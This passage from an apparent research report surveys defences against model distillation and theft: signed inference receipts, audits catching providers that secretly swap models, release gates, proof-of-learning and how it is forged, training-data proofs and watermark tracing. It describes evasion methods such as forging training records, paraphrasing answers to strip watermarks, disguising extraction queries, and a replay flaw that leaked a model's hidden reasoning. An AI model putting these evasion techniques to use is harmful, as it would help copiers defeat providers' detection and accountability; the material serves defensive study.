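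| Time of the answer | No independent check, because the software reads its own clock |
| Sequence number | No independent check, because the software does its own counting |

The checker has to get the public key from the attestation document or another trusted source. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, points out that a key enclosed with the receipt shows only that nobody has altered the receipt. A forger can make a new key, sign a false receipt and enclose the matching public key.

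A receipt that passes every check proves that approved software signed a statement about a particular question and answer. Tsyrulnikov points out that it doesn't prove the model gave that answer to that question, or even that the software loaded the model's files. The checker has to trust the software on both points, so someone must have examined what the approved version does. The hardware also usually produces the attestation document when the software starts, possibly weeks before the answer. And the receipt covers only the main processor, although large models run mostly on graphics processors.

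Tsyrulnikov treats the sequence number as information only, so a gap is not a reason to reject a receipt. If an auditor has numbers 56 and 58, there was probably a 57, but the count starts again whenever the software restarts, and compromised software can write any number.

A better way for customers to check that a receipt is new is to send a random number with the question and look for it in the receipt. This convinces only the customer who chose the number, because a court examining the receipt a year later can't tell when the customer chose it.

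Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has demonstrated receipts on three cloud set-ups. Amazon's Nitro system is the only one where the company's software fully checks that the receipt, the signing key and the attestation document belong together.

### A signed answer in a copier's training file

Imagine that a copier asks for the greatest common divisor through a reseller's account, and the provider returns the sentence with a receipt. The copier's program saves the question and the sentence as one line of a training file and ignores the receipt. Nothing in the saved sentence shows that it ever had one. (Watermarks, which are patterns in the wording itself, are meant to survive this kind of copying.)

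If the provider kept its own copy of the receipt and later obtains the training file, it can hash the saved sentence and look for a match. The text must be identical, because changing "is 21" to "= 21", or adding a space at the end, gives a different digest. Tsyrulnikov also lets each service decide which data count as the response. If a service hashes the sentence along with a request number and billing details, hashing the sentence alone won't produce a match, even if the copier left it unchanged.

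A provider can't use signatures or receipts to trace its outputs after a copier trains a student model on them. The student model generates its own answers, which lack the provider's signature even when the wording is identical. Inference receipts also don't record what another company used to train its model.

Receipts are therefore most useful if a court or a leak gives the provider access to the copier's files. A match on "21" would mean little, because any competent model gives that answer. A byte-for-byte match on thousands of long programs would be very strong evidence that the text came from the provider's model. An ordinary log could provide the same matches, but the copier could accuse the provider of writing it afterwards. A receipt from attested hardware is harder to fake. Tsyrulnikov notes that an independent public log could add a trustworthy date, although it couldn't reveal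 receipts that the provider never submitted.

The match still wouldn't show how the text reached the copier, who may have bought it from a reseller or found it online. An AIR receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, but none identifies the customer, so the provider has to use its own records to connect the answer to an account.

A careless copier might save the signed receipts along with the replies. Nobody without the signing key could have made those receipts, so the provider could use them to show that the copier, or whoever supplied the copier's data, got the replies from the provider's service.

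If a provider accused a company of distillation, the company could also defend itself with receipts showing that its training answers came from an open model it was allowed to use. But the receipts can't show that the company has disclosed all its training answers, so it could leave out those that came from somewhere else.

### IMMACULATE and the dishonest provider

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than it advertises, or by running the right model with less precise arithmetic. It can also charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never produced. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor catch a provider that does any of these things regularly, without seeing the model's weights.

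The provider first publishes a commitment to the model it promises to run, which is a digest that ties the provider to the weights without revealing anything about them. While generating each answer, the provider records the scores behind every choice of token, then sends the customer a commitment to those scores with the answer.

The auditor sends questions like any other customer. Once it has an answer, it reveals who it is and demands a proof. The provider must then run the promised model again, in a way the auditor can verify, and show how closely the results match the recorded scores.

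The results never match exactly, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. A tiny difference can change one token, and everything after it may then be different too. The second run therefore has to follow the tokens the customer actually received. At each one, the proof compares the two sets of probabilities:

distance = ½ × Σ |recorded probability − probability from the promised model|

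If the recorded probabilities for two candidate tokens are 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.01 when the promised model gives 69% and 31%, and 0.2 when it gives 50% each. In tests on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in an honest run, 1.7% with less precise arithmetic, and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter version was substituted.

A single audit often misses a dishonest answer. Guo and colleagues set their thresholds so strictly that they expect fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest answers. At that setting, they caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those with less precise arithmetic. The auditor makes up for this by asking many questions. If it catches 1% of dishonest answers, and the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each question has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating.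 The number of questions needed for a 95% chance is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rates. No honest answer in the tests triggered an alarm, so Guo and colleagues estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results.

Recording the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1%. Generating a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. If an answer takes 5 seconds, its proof takes between 33 and 75 minutes, and 3,000 proofs a day would keep roughly 70 to 160 machines busy. Guo and colleagues call this negligible for a service that handles billions of requests a day, which seems fair, but a small provider would notice it. The prototype also produces its proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't avoid special hardware entirely.

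The audit fails if the provider can recognise the auditor, because the provider can then run the promised model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else. Three thousand coordinated questions are the kind of activity that a provider's extraction detectors flag, so an auditor may have to disguise its questions as ordinary traffic, as someone trying to copy the model would.

IMMACULATE protects the customer from the provider. It does not stop someone copying the model, who receives the same answers and commitments as everyone else. An AIR receipt also mainly lets customers check that they got what they paid for.

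Signed receipts could help the trade in stolen answers. A company that buys resellers' logs can't be sure which answers came from Claude. If every answer came with a receipt that named the model, the buyer could check each one and pay more for the genuine ones. A provider could reduce this risk by issuing receipts only to customers who need them.

### Das's proposal to control the release

In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) argues that receipts come too late to protect a model. If the software that writes receipts fails, the customer still gets the answer, and an auditor may notice the missing receipt afterwards. Even a perfect receipt for an improper release only proves that the release happened. Das wants a gate that checks information before it leaves the provider and gives the customer nothing if the check fails.

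*Beyond Attestation* is an Internet-Draft by a single independent inventor, Sangam Das, and is not an IETF standard. Das also has a commercial interest in the design. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), published on the IETF's website, discloses a related patent application. No claims have been granted yet. Das offers reasonable terms, possibly including a fee, for licensing any claims that an adopted standard would need.

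The gate is for information more revealing than an ordinary answer, such as the probabilities of all the candidate tokens or the model's internal states. It works in five steps:

1. The model computes the information, and the system holds it inside a protected area.
2. The system checks who is asking, which model and kind of information are involved, where the information is going, and whether the customer has any allowance left.
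3. A protected counter records the use of one unit of the allowance.
4. The system issues a permit for this release to this destination.
5. A gate at the edge of the protected area checks the permit, then releases the information or refuses.

In Das's example, a company evaluating a model may receive 100 responses with detailed probabilities. The counter for these responses has to be in storage that nobody can reset by restoring an old copy of the server.

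| Attempt | Protected counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks for its 100th response | Goes from 99 to 100 | Released |
| It asks for a 101st | Stays at 100 | Computed but withheld |
| An attacker restores a copy of the server saved after 20 responses | Still 100 | Withheld |
| An attacker reuses the permit for response 100 | Still 100, with the permit spent | Refused |
| Two requests arrive when one response is left | Goes from 99 to 100 | One released, one refused |
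| An attacker exports the data through a debugging tool | May not change | Stopped only if the gate controls that route too |

A customer who only has access to the API can't restore an old copy of the provider's server, so an ordinary quota in a well-built database would work about as well against that customer as the protected counter. The counter is more useful when a company's model runs on someone else's machines, or when the company distrusts some of its own staff. Das acknowledges that the design can't stop an insider who controls the gate.

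The protection provided by a limit of 100 depends on what the system counts, which Das leaves to each provider. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on the last layer of a language model needs about 2,050 lists of scores for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The model produces one list for each token it writes, so if each response contained the full scores for 500 tokens, five responses would be enough. If the system instead limited each company to 100 lists, one company could not complete the attack alone, but 21 companies could by pooling their 2,100 lists.

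### What the gate lets through

Das admits that ordinary answers can still be used for training. Known distillation campaigns have mostly relied on the text that a chatbot or API normally returns, and the gate is not meant to restrict that text. The gate would therefore have done little to stop most of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

The gate also depends on the system labelling information correctly. Das warns that compromised software could label sensitive data as an ordinary answer, and recommends deciding the label inside the protected area. The problem can also arise without compromised software. In the 2026 replay attack, the weaker Claude model wrote the stronger model's hidden reasoning into its own visible answer, so a gate that treated visible answers as ordinary would have released that reasoning. To stop this, the gate would need something like Anthropic's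 classifier to detect the reasoning in the text.

If several customers share an allowance of 100 responses, one of them can use it all up to shut out the rest. Das recommends giving each customer a separate allowance where possible.

Das has published a small test program that passed all 14 of its tests, including attempts to reuse a permit and competing requests for the last unit of an allowance. The program keeps its counter in an ordinary database file, so the count survives a restart, but anyone who can restore an older copy of the disk can reset it. The program therefore would not stop the attacker in the table who restores an old copy of the server. Das acknowledges this, and the program reports its rollback protection as absent. Nobody has yet measured how much the full design would slow a commercial AI service.

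## Training records as proof of ownership

Researchers have designed records of how a model was trained, which inference receipts don't include. They hope the true owner of a disputed model can use these records to show how it was made, and that a thief can't. This hope is reasonable when someone has stolen the model's files. It is much weaker against distillation, because the copier trains the student model and can also show how it was made.

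### Signed model files

The simplest record is a signed statement about the finished files. C2PA calls these statements manifests and recommends them for models as well as for pictures and text. Its guidance gives the example of a brain-scan model with one file for the network's layout and another for its parameters. The manifest lists a digest of each file, so a hospital that downloads the model can tell if anyone has changed even one parameter.

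A manifest can also list a model's ingredients, such as its training data or the base model that a company fine-tuned. If the manifest for each version saved during training identifies the previous version, the manifests record the model's lineage. But the signer supplies all of this information, so a thief can discard the owner's manifest, sign the same files with another key and name an invented data set. Both signatures will be valid. A student model has different files, so the original's digests can't be used to show that it is a copy.

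### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that should be harder to invent. Training changes a model's weights in thousands of small steps, and someone who steals the finished weights doesn't get the intermediate ones. The owner therefore keeps

proof = (W, I, H, A)

where W is a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved every k steps), I lists which training examples each step used, H contains signatures of those examples, and A holds the settings. A verifier, such as a court's expert, loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

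distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because graphics processors introduce small random differences. On a small image classifier, Jia and colleagues found that repeating a single step reproduced the weights almost exactly. Repeating all 78,000 steps from the same starting point, with the same data order, produced a model almost as far from the original as one trained independently, so the verifier has to check short segments.

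Suppose a model is a single number, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next example. The owner starts at 2.00, trains on 10, 4, 8 and 6, and saves a checkpoint every two steps.

| Segment | Examples | Recorded start | Recorded end | Verifier's result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 4 | 2.00 | 5.01 | 5.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 5.01 | 6.26 | 6.25 | 0.01 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, both segments pass. A thief who has only the final model, 6.26, might guess that the middle checkpoint was 4.00. The verifier would get 5.00 and reject the record.

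The thief could instead train the stolen model a little further and present the stolen weights as a lucky random starting point. To prevent this, the verifier tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers. The image classifier's weights failed this test after about seven training steps. An owner who started from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too.

### Forging a record more cheaply than training

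Jia and colleagues argued, but couldn't prove, that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published a forgery that took less. They invented a series of closely spaced checkpoints between random starting weights and the stolen model. Then they altered the training pictures, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them barely moved the weights. Each recomputed checkpoint therefore stayed within the tolerance of the next invented one. By their count, the basic version took less computation than honest training if the forged record had fewer than about 2,500 steps. It also worked with pictures the owner had never used.

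Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, both of which the verifier can tighten. They then found a forgery that didn't need altered pictures. The thief sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to almost zero.

Here, the thief would claim that each step moved the model a billionth of the way towards the next training example instead of halfway. The forged checkpoints run 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and so on up to 6.26. Starting from 2.04, the verifier's training leaves the number at 2.04, which is within 0.05 of the recorded 2.08, so the segment passes. Every other segment passes in the same way, whatever the training data. On a real network, inventing a checkpoint this way takes less computation than running the model once.

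Another forgery exploits how the verifier chooses which steps to check. Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest steps in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because a thief who joins two unrelated training runs leaves one very large jump between them. Checking 200 random steps out of 78,000 would find that jump only once in 390 attempts. Fang and colleagues defeated this check by making five large but genuine steps in each epoch and inventing the rest, so a verifier who checked the five largest steps saw only genuine ones.

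A thief can also hide the stolen model inside the training program. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, describe a program that minimises

error on the data + α × distance to the stolen model

With a large α, the weights reach the stolen model quickly, and the verifier can reproduce every step by running the same program. Jia and colleagues had expected the extra term to expose the thief. Chang and colleagues reply that a verifier who receives a finished program can't easily see what it does. Accepting only well-known training software would help, but companies with the most valuable models may well use their own software.

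### Repairs

Fang and colleagues stopped the known forgeries in their tests by making the tolerance relative. A segment passes only if the difference between the recorded and recomputed changes is smaller than both changes. In the honest second segment above, the model moves by about 1.25 and the difference is 0.01, so it passes. In the forged segment, the recorded change is 0.04 and the recomputed change is almost zero. The difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the recomputed change, so the segment fails.

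*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying scientists' training runs, also measures the error relative to how far the weights moved. At the end of each epoch, the scientist puts the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and records its root on a ledger, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. This saves a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints would fill 14 terabytes.

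Random checks work well against records that are mostly invented, provided the forger can't predict which segments will be drawn. If 10% of the segments are false, 30 draws will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Random checks still tend to miss a single false jump, so a verifier should also check the largest steps. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this weakness by tying short summaries of the weights to a running record, so that a forger who breaks the record can't confine the damage to a few steps.

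Chang and colleagues check a training record without seeing the training data. The verifier constructs artificial examples that would move the weights along the recorded path, trains new models on them and tests those models on real data. The examples are useful only if the path came from actual training rather than being invented from the finished weights. The earlier forgeries failed against this method in their experiments. But the method picks the best of several competing records, so it helps only if the true owner has kept one.

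None of these repairs comes with a proof that forging a record must take more computation than training. Fang and colleagues explain that such a proof would require knowing whether someone who has the final weights can find a valid training path to them with less computation, which was an open problem in learning theory. Their own attempts suggest that finding such a path is hard. When they started from new random weights, no single training example moved the model closer to the stolen one.

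The owner of one class of networks can prove ownership without a training record. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the trainer can build in a secret input that gives nearly the same output as an input of all zeros. A verifier can check this with two queries, and nobody else can feasibly find such an input, even with the complete model. Once revealed, the secret can't be used as proof again, so the owner can use it only once unless they prove they know it without showing it. There is no particular reason to expect the same secret to work on a student model trained on the original model's ordinary answers.

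### Why the date matters

A thief who obtains the owner's whole training record can submit it as proof of ownership without forging anything. Jia and colleagues therefore have the owner encrypt the proof so that only the verifier can read it. The owner also signs the proof and publishes the dated signature, so anyone who submits the same proof later is evidently copying it.

Dates also help against forgeries, because a forger has to know the final weights before making up a training history that leads to them. If an owner publishes a digest in March and releases the model in April, a thief who downloads it in May can't produce a record dated March. A ledger with an entry for every epoch is stronger evidence, since the owner's entries begin before the finished model exists. An owner who publishes nothing until after a theft loses this advantage, and an intruder who steals the model early could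 register it first.

The owner should commit to the training data at the same time. Otherwise a forger could wait to learn which steps the verifier will check and invent data only for those. Fang and colleagues point out that publishing digests of the data is enough, so the data itself can stay private until a dispute.

A date can't show who trained a model or where the data came from. A distiller can publish a digest with a genuine date on the day the student model is finished.

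### Proof of training data

In a distillation dispute, the accused company has more reason to lie about its data than about its computing. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a second valid training record, with different examples but the same final weights, would make a model appear both trained and not trained on the same data. A distiller could use such a record to hide that it trained on the teacher's answers.

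Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed this in 2023 with proof of training data, a procedure that should convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. It has to withstand forgers who are willing to spend more than the original training cost. The trainer derives a random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

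where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is a short number the trainer picks, and H is a hash function. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example gives an unrelated start and order, so a forger can't first choose a convenient path and then design data to fit it.

The verifier also looks for signs of recent memorisation:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

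Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of an example peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model has trained on it, and then fades. If the record puts a batch of text between checkpoints 6 and 7, memorisation of that text should be highest at 7. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose them on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the tests would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The verifier can then rerun the suspicious segments.

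If a record passes, the verifier can be fairly confident that the model trained on most of the listed data, in roughly the listed order. It is harder to rule out unlisted data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test for memorisation. A large addition can be detected because it moves the weights further than expected. In the experiments, adding 5% of text from a different source to one segment was detectable, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller additions can go undetected.

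That leaves room for a useful amount of distillation. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would be about 2% of one segment. Khilar's small student model gained 15.9 percentage points in mathematics from 10,000 queries.

### The honestly trained copy

Suppose a company collects a million programming answers from Claude, trains a student model on them, and keeps a complete record of the training. The record is valid because the starting weights are legitimate, every segment of the training can be reproduced, and the data and dates are recorded accurately. Anthropic could produce an equally valid record for Claude, but it would not contradict the company's record, because the two describe different models.

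Comparing the weights wouldn't help much either. Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random choices, and the resulting weights differed by more than their own typical size. A student with a different design can't be compared this way at all. Jia and colleagues accept that a proof of learning can't prevent extraction or link a model to a copy trained on its answers. But it can stop the distiller from claiming to have trained the original.

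The dispute therefore depends on where the training examples came from. A record can prove that the student trained on the answer "The greatest common divisor is 21", but not whether an employee, an open model or Claude wrote it. To settle that, the court would need to compare the student's training data with Anthropic's interaction log. Even a match would not show whether the company that trained the student collected the answers itself or bought them from a reseller.

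The accused company may refuse to show its data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let it prove that it trained the model correctly on a committed data set without revealing the model or the data, as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company makes such a proof and an auditor can later request further calculations. One such calculation could count the training examples that also appear in the provider's log. The survey describes training as substantially harder to prove than a single answer, because a training run is much longer and more complex. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) focuses on fine-tuning, the stage where a distiller would often use the teacher's answers.

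Matching text fails if the distiller rewrites the teacher's answers before training. It also fails if the distiller uses the teacher as a grader, as DeepSeek did in some of its requests to Claude. Proof of training data doesn't cover grading either, because in reinforcement learning the trainer can't commit to the data in advance. The owner would then have to rely on account records or on statistical tests of the student.

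A company also has little reason to keep a record that could be used against it, unless a law or a customer requires one. It has more reason to keep training records if it expects to be falsely accused. Unlike receipts for its training answers, a proof of training data can at least rule out large hidden additions to that data.

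## Watermarks and fingerprints that survive copying

A company accused of distillation can refuse to share its training files, but it usually wants the public to use the finished model. The owner of the original can therefore question the suspected copy and check its answers for a watermark or fingerprint. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its model's answers, hoping that a student model trained on them will reproduce some of it. A fingerprint is a trait the provider's model already has, which a student may also pick up from the answers.

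### A secret quarter of the vocabulary

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", it could write "grey" or "overcast". The best-known watermark, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, uses these choices. Before each word, the software combines the last few words with a secret key and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, called the green list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green words. "Grey" may be green after "cold and" but not after "dull and", so a reader sees no pattern.

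Anyone with the key can rebuild the list at each position and count the green words in a text. In text written without the key, about a quarter of the words will be green by luck. The test statistic is

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

where T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones and p is the share expected by chance. A text of 200 words should have about 50 green ones. If it has 80, then

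z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / 6.12 ≈ 4.9

so the count is 4.9 standard deviations too high. Unmarked text would have that many green words about twice in a million tries. In a text of 50 words, the same 40% share gives a z of only 2.4, which happens by luck more than once in a hundred.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that doesn't favour any word overall. The model chooses at random between words such as "grey" and "overcast", but a key and the preceding words supply the random number, so someone with the key can check whether the choices fit. Anthropic introduced the watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists supported models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2.

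Any such watermark works only where more than one word would be acceptable. After "2 + 2 =", for example, only "4" is correct. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the pattern than other text because so much of it has to be exact. This makes the watermark less effective against distillers, many of whom want programming answers.

### What a student inherits

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark's word preferences without seeing the key, so it might learn to write "grey" after "cold and" slightly more often than it otherwise would. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called such text radioactive because it leaves a trace in any model trained on it. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a watermark that favored a "green" quarter of the vocabulary, selected according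 to the previous two tokens. Then they trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text.

The trace in the student model is much fainter than the mark in the original text. The green lists for different pairs of tokens are unrelated, so whatever the student model learned about "cold and" has no effect after "dull and". Sander and colleagues therefore scored only the positions where the preceding pair also occurred in marked text, and scored hundreds of thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred.

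The test had to reach a p-value below one in 100,000, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if the student had never trained on marked text. When testers could only query the student and didn't know which of the teacher's answers it had trained on, at least 10% of its training text had to be marked. With the student's weights, 5% was enough. With a record of the answers the copier received, 1% was enough even without the weights. A provider that has linked a copier's accounts and still has the logs can therefore run a much stronger test.

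The test questions contain marked text, so the count has to exclude phrases that the student repeats from them. Otherwise, the student gets credit for green words it didn't choose. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeats, students that had never trained on marked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like near-certain proof that they had. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such students.

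They also tried to remove the trace by training the student again on human-written text. With 10% of the original training text marked and full access to the weights, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. The number of preceding tokens that set the green list mattered more. In a separate test, where all the training text was marked and the testers saw only the student's answers, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

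### Ranking the real key against decoys

Counting green words works only if the student repeats particular combinations of tokens. A copier can make such repeats less informative by collecting answers at a low temperature, a setting that makes the teacher stick to its likeliest words. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta that treats the suspect's answers as training material instead:

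1. The teacher answers 512 questions under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each set of answers, the tester calculates how training on it would shift the weights of a small, ordinary model. The tester does the same for answers from the suspect.
3. The tester removes the shifts that answers from ordinary models have in common, which mostly reflect the subject and the format.
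4. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining shift matches the suspect's.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model was never trained on marked answers, the real key is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models from 24 base models, each on 1,900 solutions to mathematics problems. When the watermark was based on the previous token, their test detected 79% of the students at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, compared with 29% for a test that counts tokens. When it was based on the previous three tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. The test also worked on SynthID, the method behind Claude's watermark, detecting every student with one token and 78% with three.

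When 10% or less of the solutions were marked, the test did no better than chance. But 10% was only 190 solutions, compared with roughly 10,000 instructions in the 2024 experiment, so a large campaign may be detectable even if it dilutes its data.

Neither storing the student's weights at slightly lower precision nor further training by reinforcement learning affected the result much. But when Chang and colleagues gave the students ordinary further training on unmarked reasoning, detection fell to roughly chance, and with the one-token watermark the students' score on school mathematics rose by 4.8 percentage points. So a copier could remove the visible trace and end up with a better model. A test with full access to the weights still found the trace in 82% of these students at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it also used the copier's own training text, which a provider seldom has.

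The test also depends on the subject of the questions. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher showed almost no sign of copying when the questions were about programming or were ordinary chat. A provider that tests the wrong subject will probably miss the copying.

### Six attacks against ten defences

Inventors usually test a watermark under conditions they choose themselves. The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested ten defences under shared conditions, most of them with only 1,000 queries. Two of the researchers, Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, also designed one of the ten defences, the MMD query detector.

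All six attacks train a student model on text from a teacher model. SeqKD, the simplest, takes questions from a fixed list and trains directly on the answers. Model Leeching puts questions into templates and keeps only the final answers. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups. SODA, LoRD and GAD also use the student's own attempts, for instance by training the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, SeqKD did about as well as any of the others. Its students averaged 61.1% on six standard tests, the same as SODA's, while LoRD and GAD students scored 57.4% and 55.8%.

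The researchers tested four groups of defences with a Qwen teacher and student. They tested the query detectors against two of the six attacks and the other defences against three.

| Group | Defences | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Query detectors | MMD, SEAT, PRADA | MMD and SEAT caught all QEDKS traffic and at most 5% of SeqKD traffic; PRADA caught at most 5% of either |
| Answers altered to teach less | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | ADS cut the QEDKS student from 63.3% to 59.8%; the other changes were about one point or less |
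| Marks in the answers | Radioactivity, GINSEW, ADFP | No reliable difference between students trained on marked and unmarked answers |
| Comparison with the teacher | DuFFin | Ranked most copies below models that had copied nothing |

DuFFin measures how often the teacher and the suspect give the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions. The highest agreement, 71%, came from a model that had not been extracted from the teacher. That model was a smaller member of the teacher's Qwen family, which made it a hard case, but a court would be unlikely to accept a test that scores an innocent model higher than every actual copy.

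The watermark of Sander and colleagues, which the benchmark calls Radioactivity, gave these p-values:

| How the student was trained | On unmarked answers | On marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The watermark left no detectable trace in the SeqKD student, and the SODA student looked more suspicious without the watermark than with it. The QEDKS result is the most worrying because a student that had never seen a marked answer got a p-value of about one in 38 million. An owner who tested only this student would have felt sure that it had been trained on marked answers.

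These results are compatible with the earlier work because the conditions were much harder. Each student trained on 1,000 answers rather than 100,000 instructions, and the watermark depended on the previous four tokens, the length at which the trace in the 2024 study had almost vanished. The benchmark also adjusted only a small set of added weights in each student, a lighter form of training that weakened the trace in both the 2024 study and the Meta one. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about small campaigns than about those with millions of exchanges.

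### Rewriting the answers before training

A copier who suspects a watermark can rewrite the answers before training on them. The benchmark tested rewriting with DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, and with machine translation from English to French and back. The next table gives the results for Radioactivity with SeqKD students. A higher similarity score means the student's answers are closer to the teacher's.

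| Answers used for training | Student's accuracy | Similarity to teacher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 58.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Marked | 58.1% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.1% | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Marked, then translated twice | 48.6% | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Rewriting the marked answers moved the p-value back towards that of a student that had not copied the model. However, even without rewriting, the student trained on marked answers had a p-value of 0.31, which is no evidence of copying, so there was hardly any trace to remove. The other two marks left no trace, and paraphrasing raised GINSEW's score. Across all three marks, paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and double translation lowered it by 5 to 11.

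The harm to the student is the better-supported finding, though it may not last. DIPPER dates from 2023 and rewrote three sentences at a time without access to the rest of the answer. A copier could use a current language model, which would probably keep more of the reasoning intact. A copier could also skip the rewriting and then train the student further on clean text, which improved the student in Meta's experiment.

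### Finding the teacher without a watermark

Most answers that copiers have collected so far carry no watermark, because providers have only recently begun to add them. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a suspected model with an earlier version of itself to look for traces of copying that nobody added deliberately.

They take text from each possible teacher and measure how well the suspect predicts it, then subtract how well the earlier version predicted it:

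score = earlier version's average error − suspect's average error

Suppose the suspect's error is 0.80 on text from teacher A and 0.70 on text from teacher B, and the earlier version's errors were 1.10 and 0.75. The suspect has improved by 0.30 on A's text and by only 0.05 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher. The suspect's lower error on B's text may only mean that B's text is easier to predict.

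In 19 controlled experiments with four candidate teachers, this method picked the right one every time. With ten candidates, it also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 for all seven published models known to have learned from its output. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Measuring only the suspect's error, without comparing it to the earlier version's, failed for most teachers.

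Deciding whether a model learned from any of the candidates is harder. The tester has to set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next one, and the actual lead depends heavily on the teacher. When the researchers set the threshold using students of the same teacher, 83% of the controlled verdicts were right. This fell to 61% for a teacher not included in the calibration. They also repeated the 19 experiments with the true teacher missing from the list, and in five the test named a different model with high confidence.

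Rawat and colleagues also found that the method needs the teacher's reasoning. When they compared the suspects with only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. Anthropic or OpenAI could run the test with their own hidden traces, but outsiders couldn't check the result. The tester also needs the suspect's token probabilities, which many APIs don't return, and an earlier version of the suspect that had little contact with the candidate teachers.

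That last condition is getting harder to meet because models already learn from one another in long chains. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, it identified R1 as the most likely teacher, which fits the release dates. They call this result preliminary because the method assumes a single teacher at the last stage of training, and real models may have had several. A model that learned from a student of R1 might also look much like one that learned directly from R1.

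### Kimi K3 and Claude

While the replay flaw was open, Panfilov and colleagues recovered reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. They later used it to examine Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, by giving Kimi the first 1% of Opus's reasoning on a problem and letting it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. For one geometry problem, the fragment was just "This is a known". Opus had gone on to name the competition and state the answer. Kimi also named the competition, then worked the problem out.

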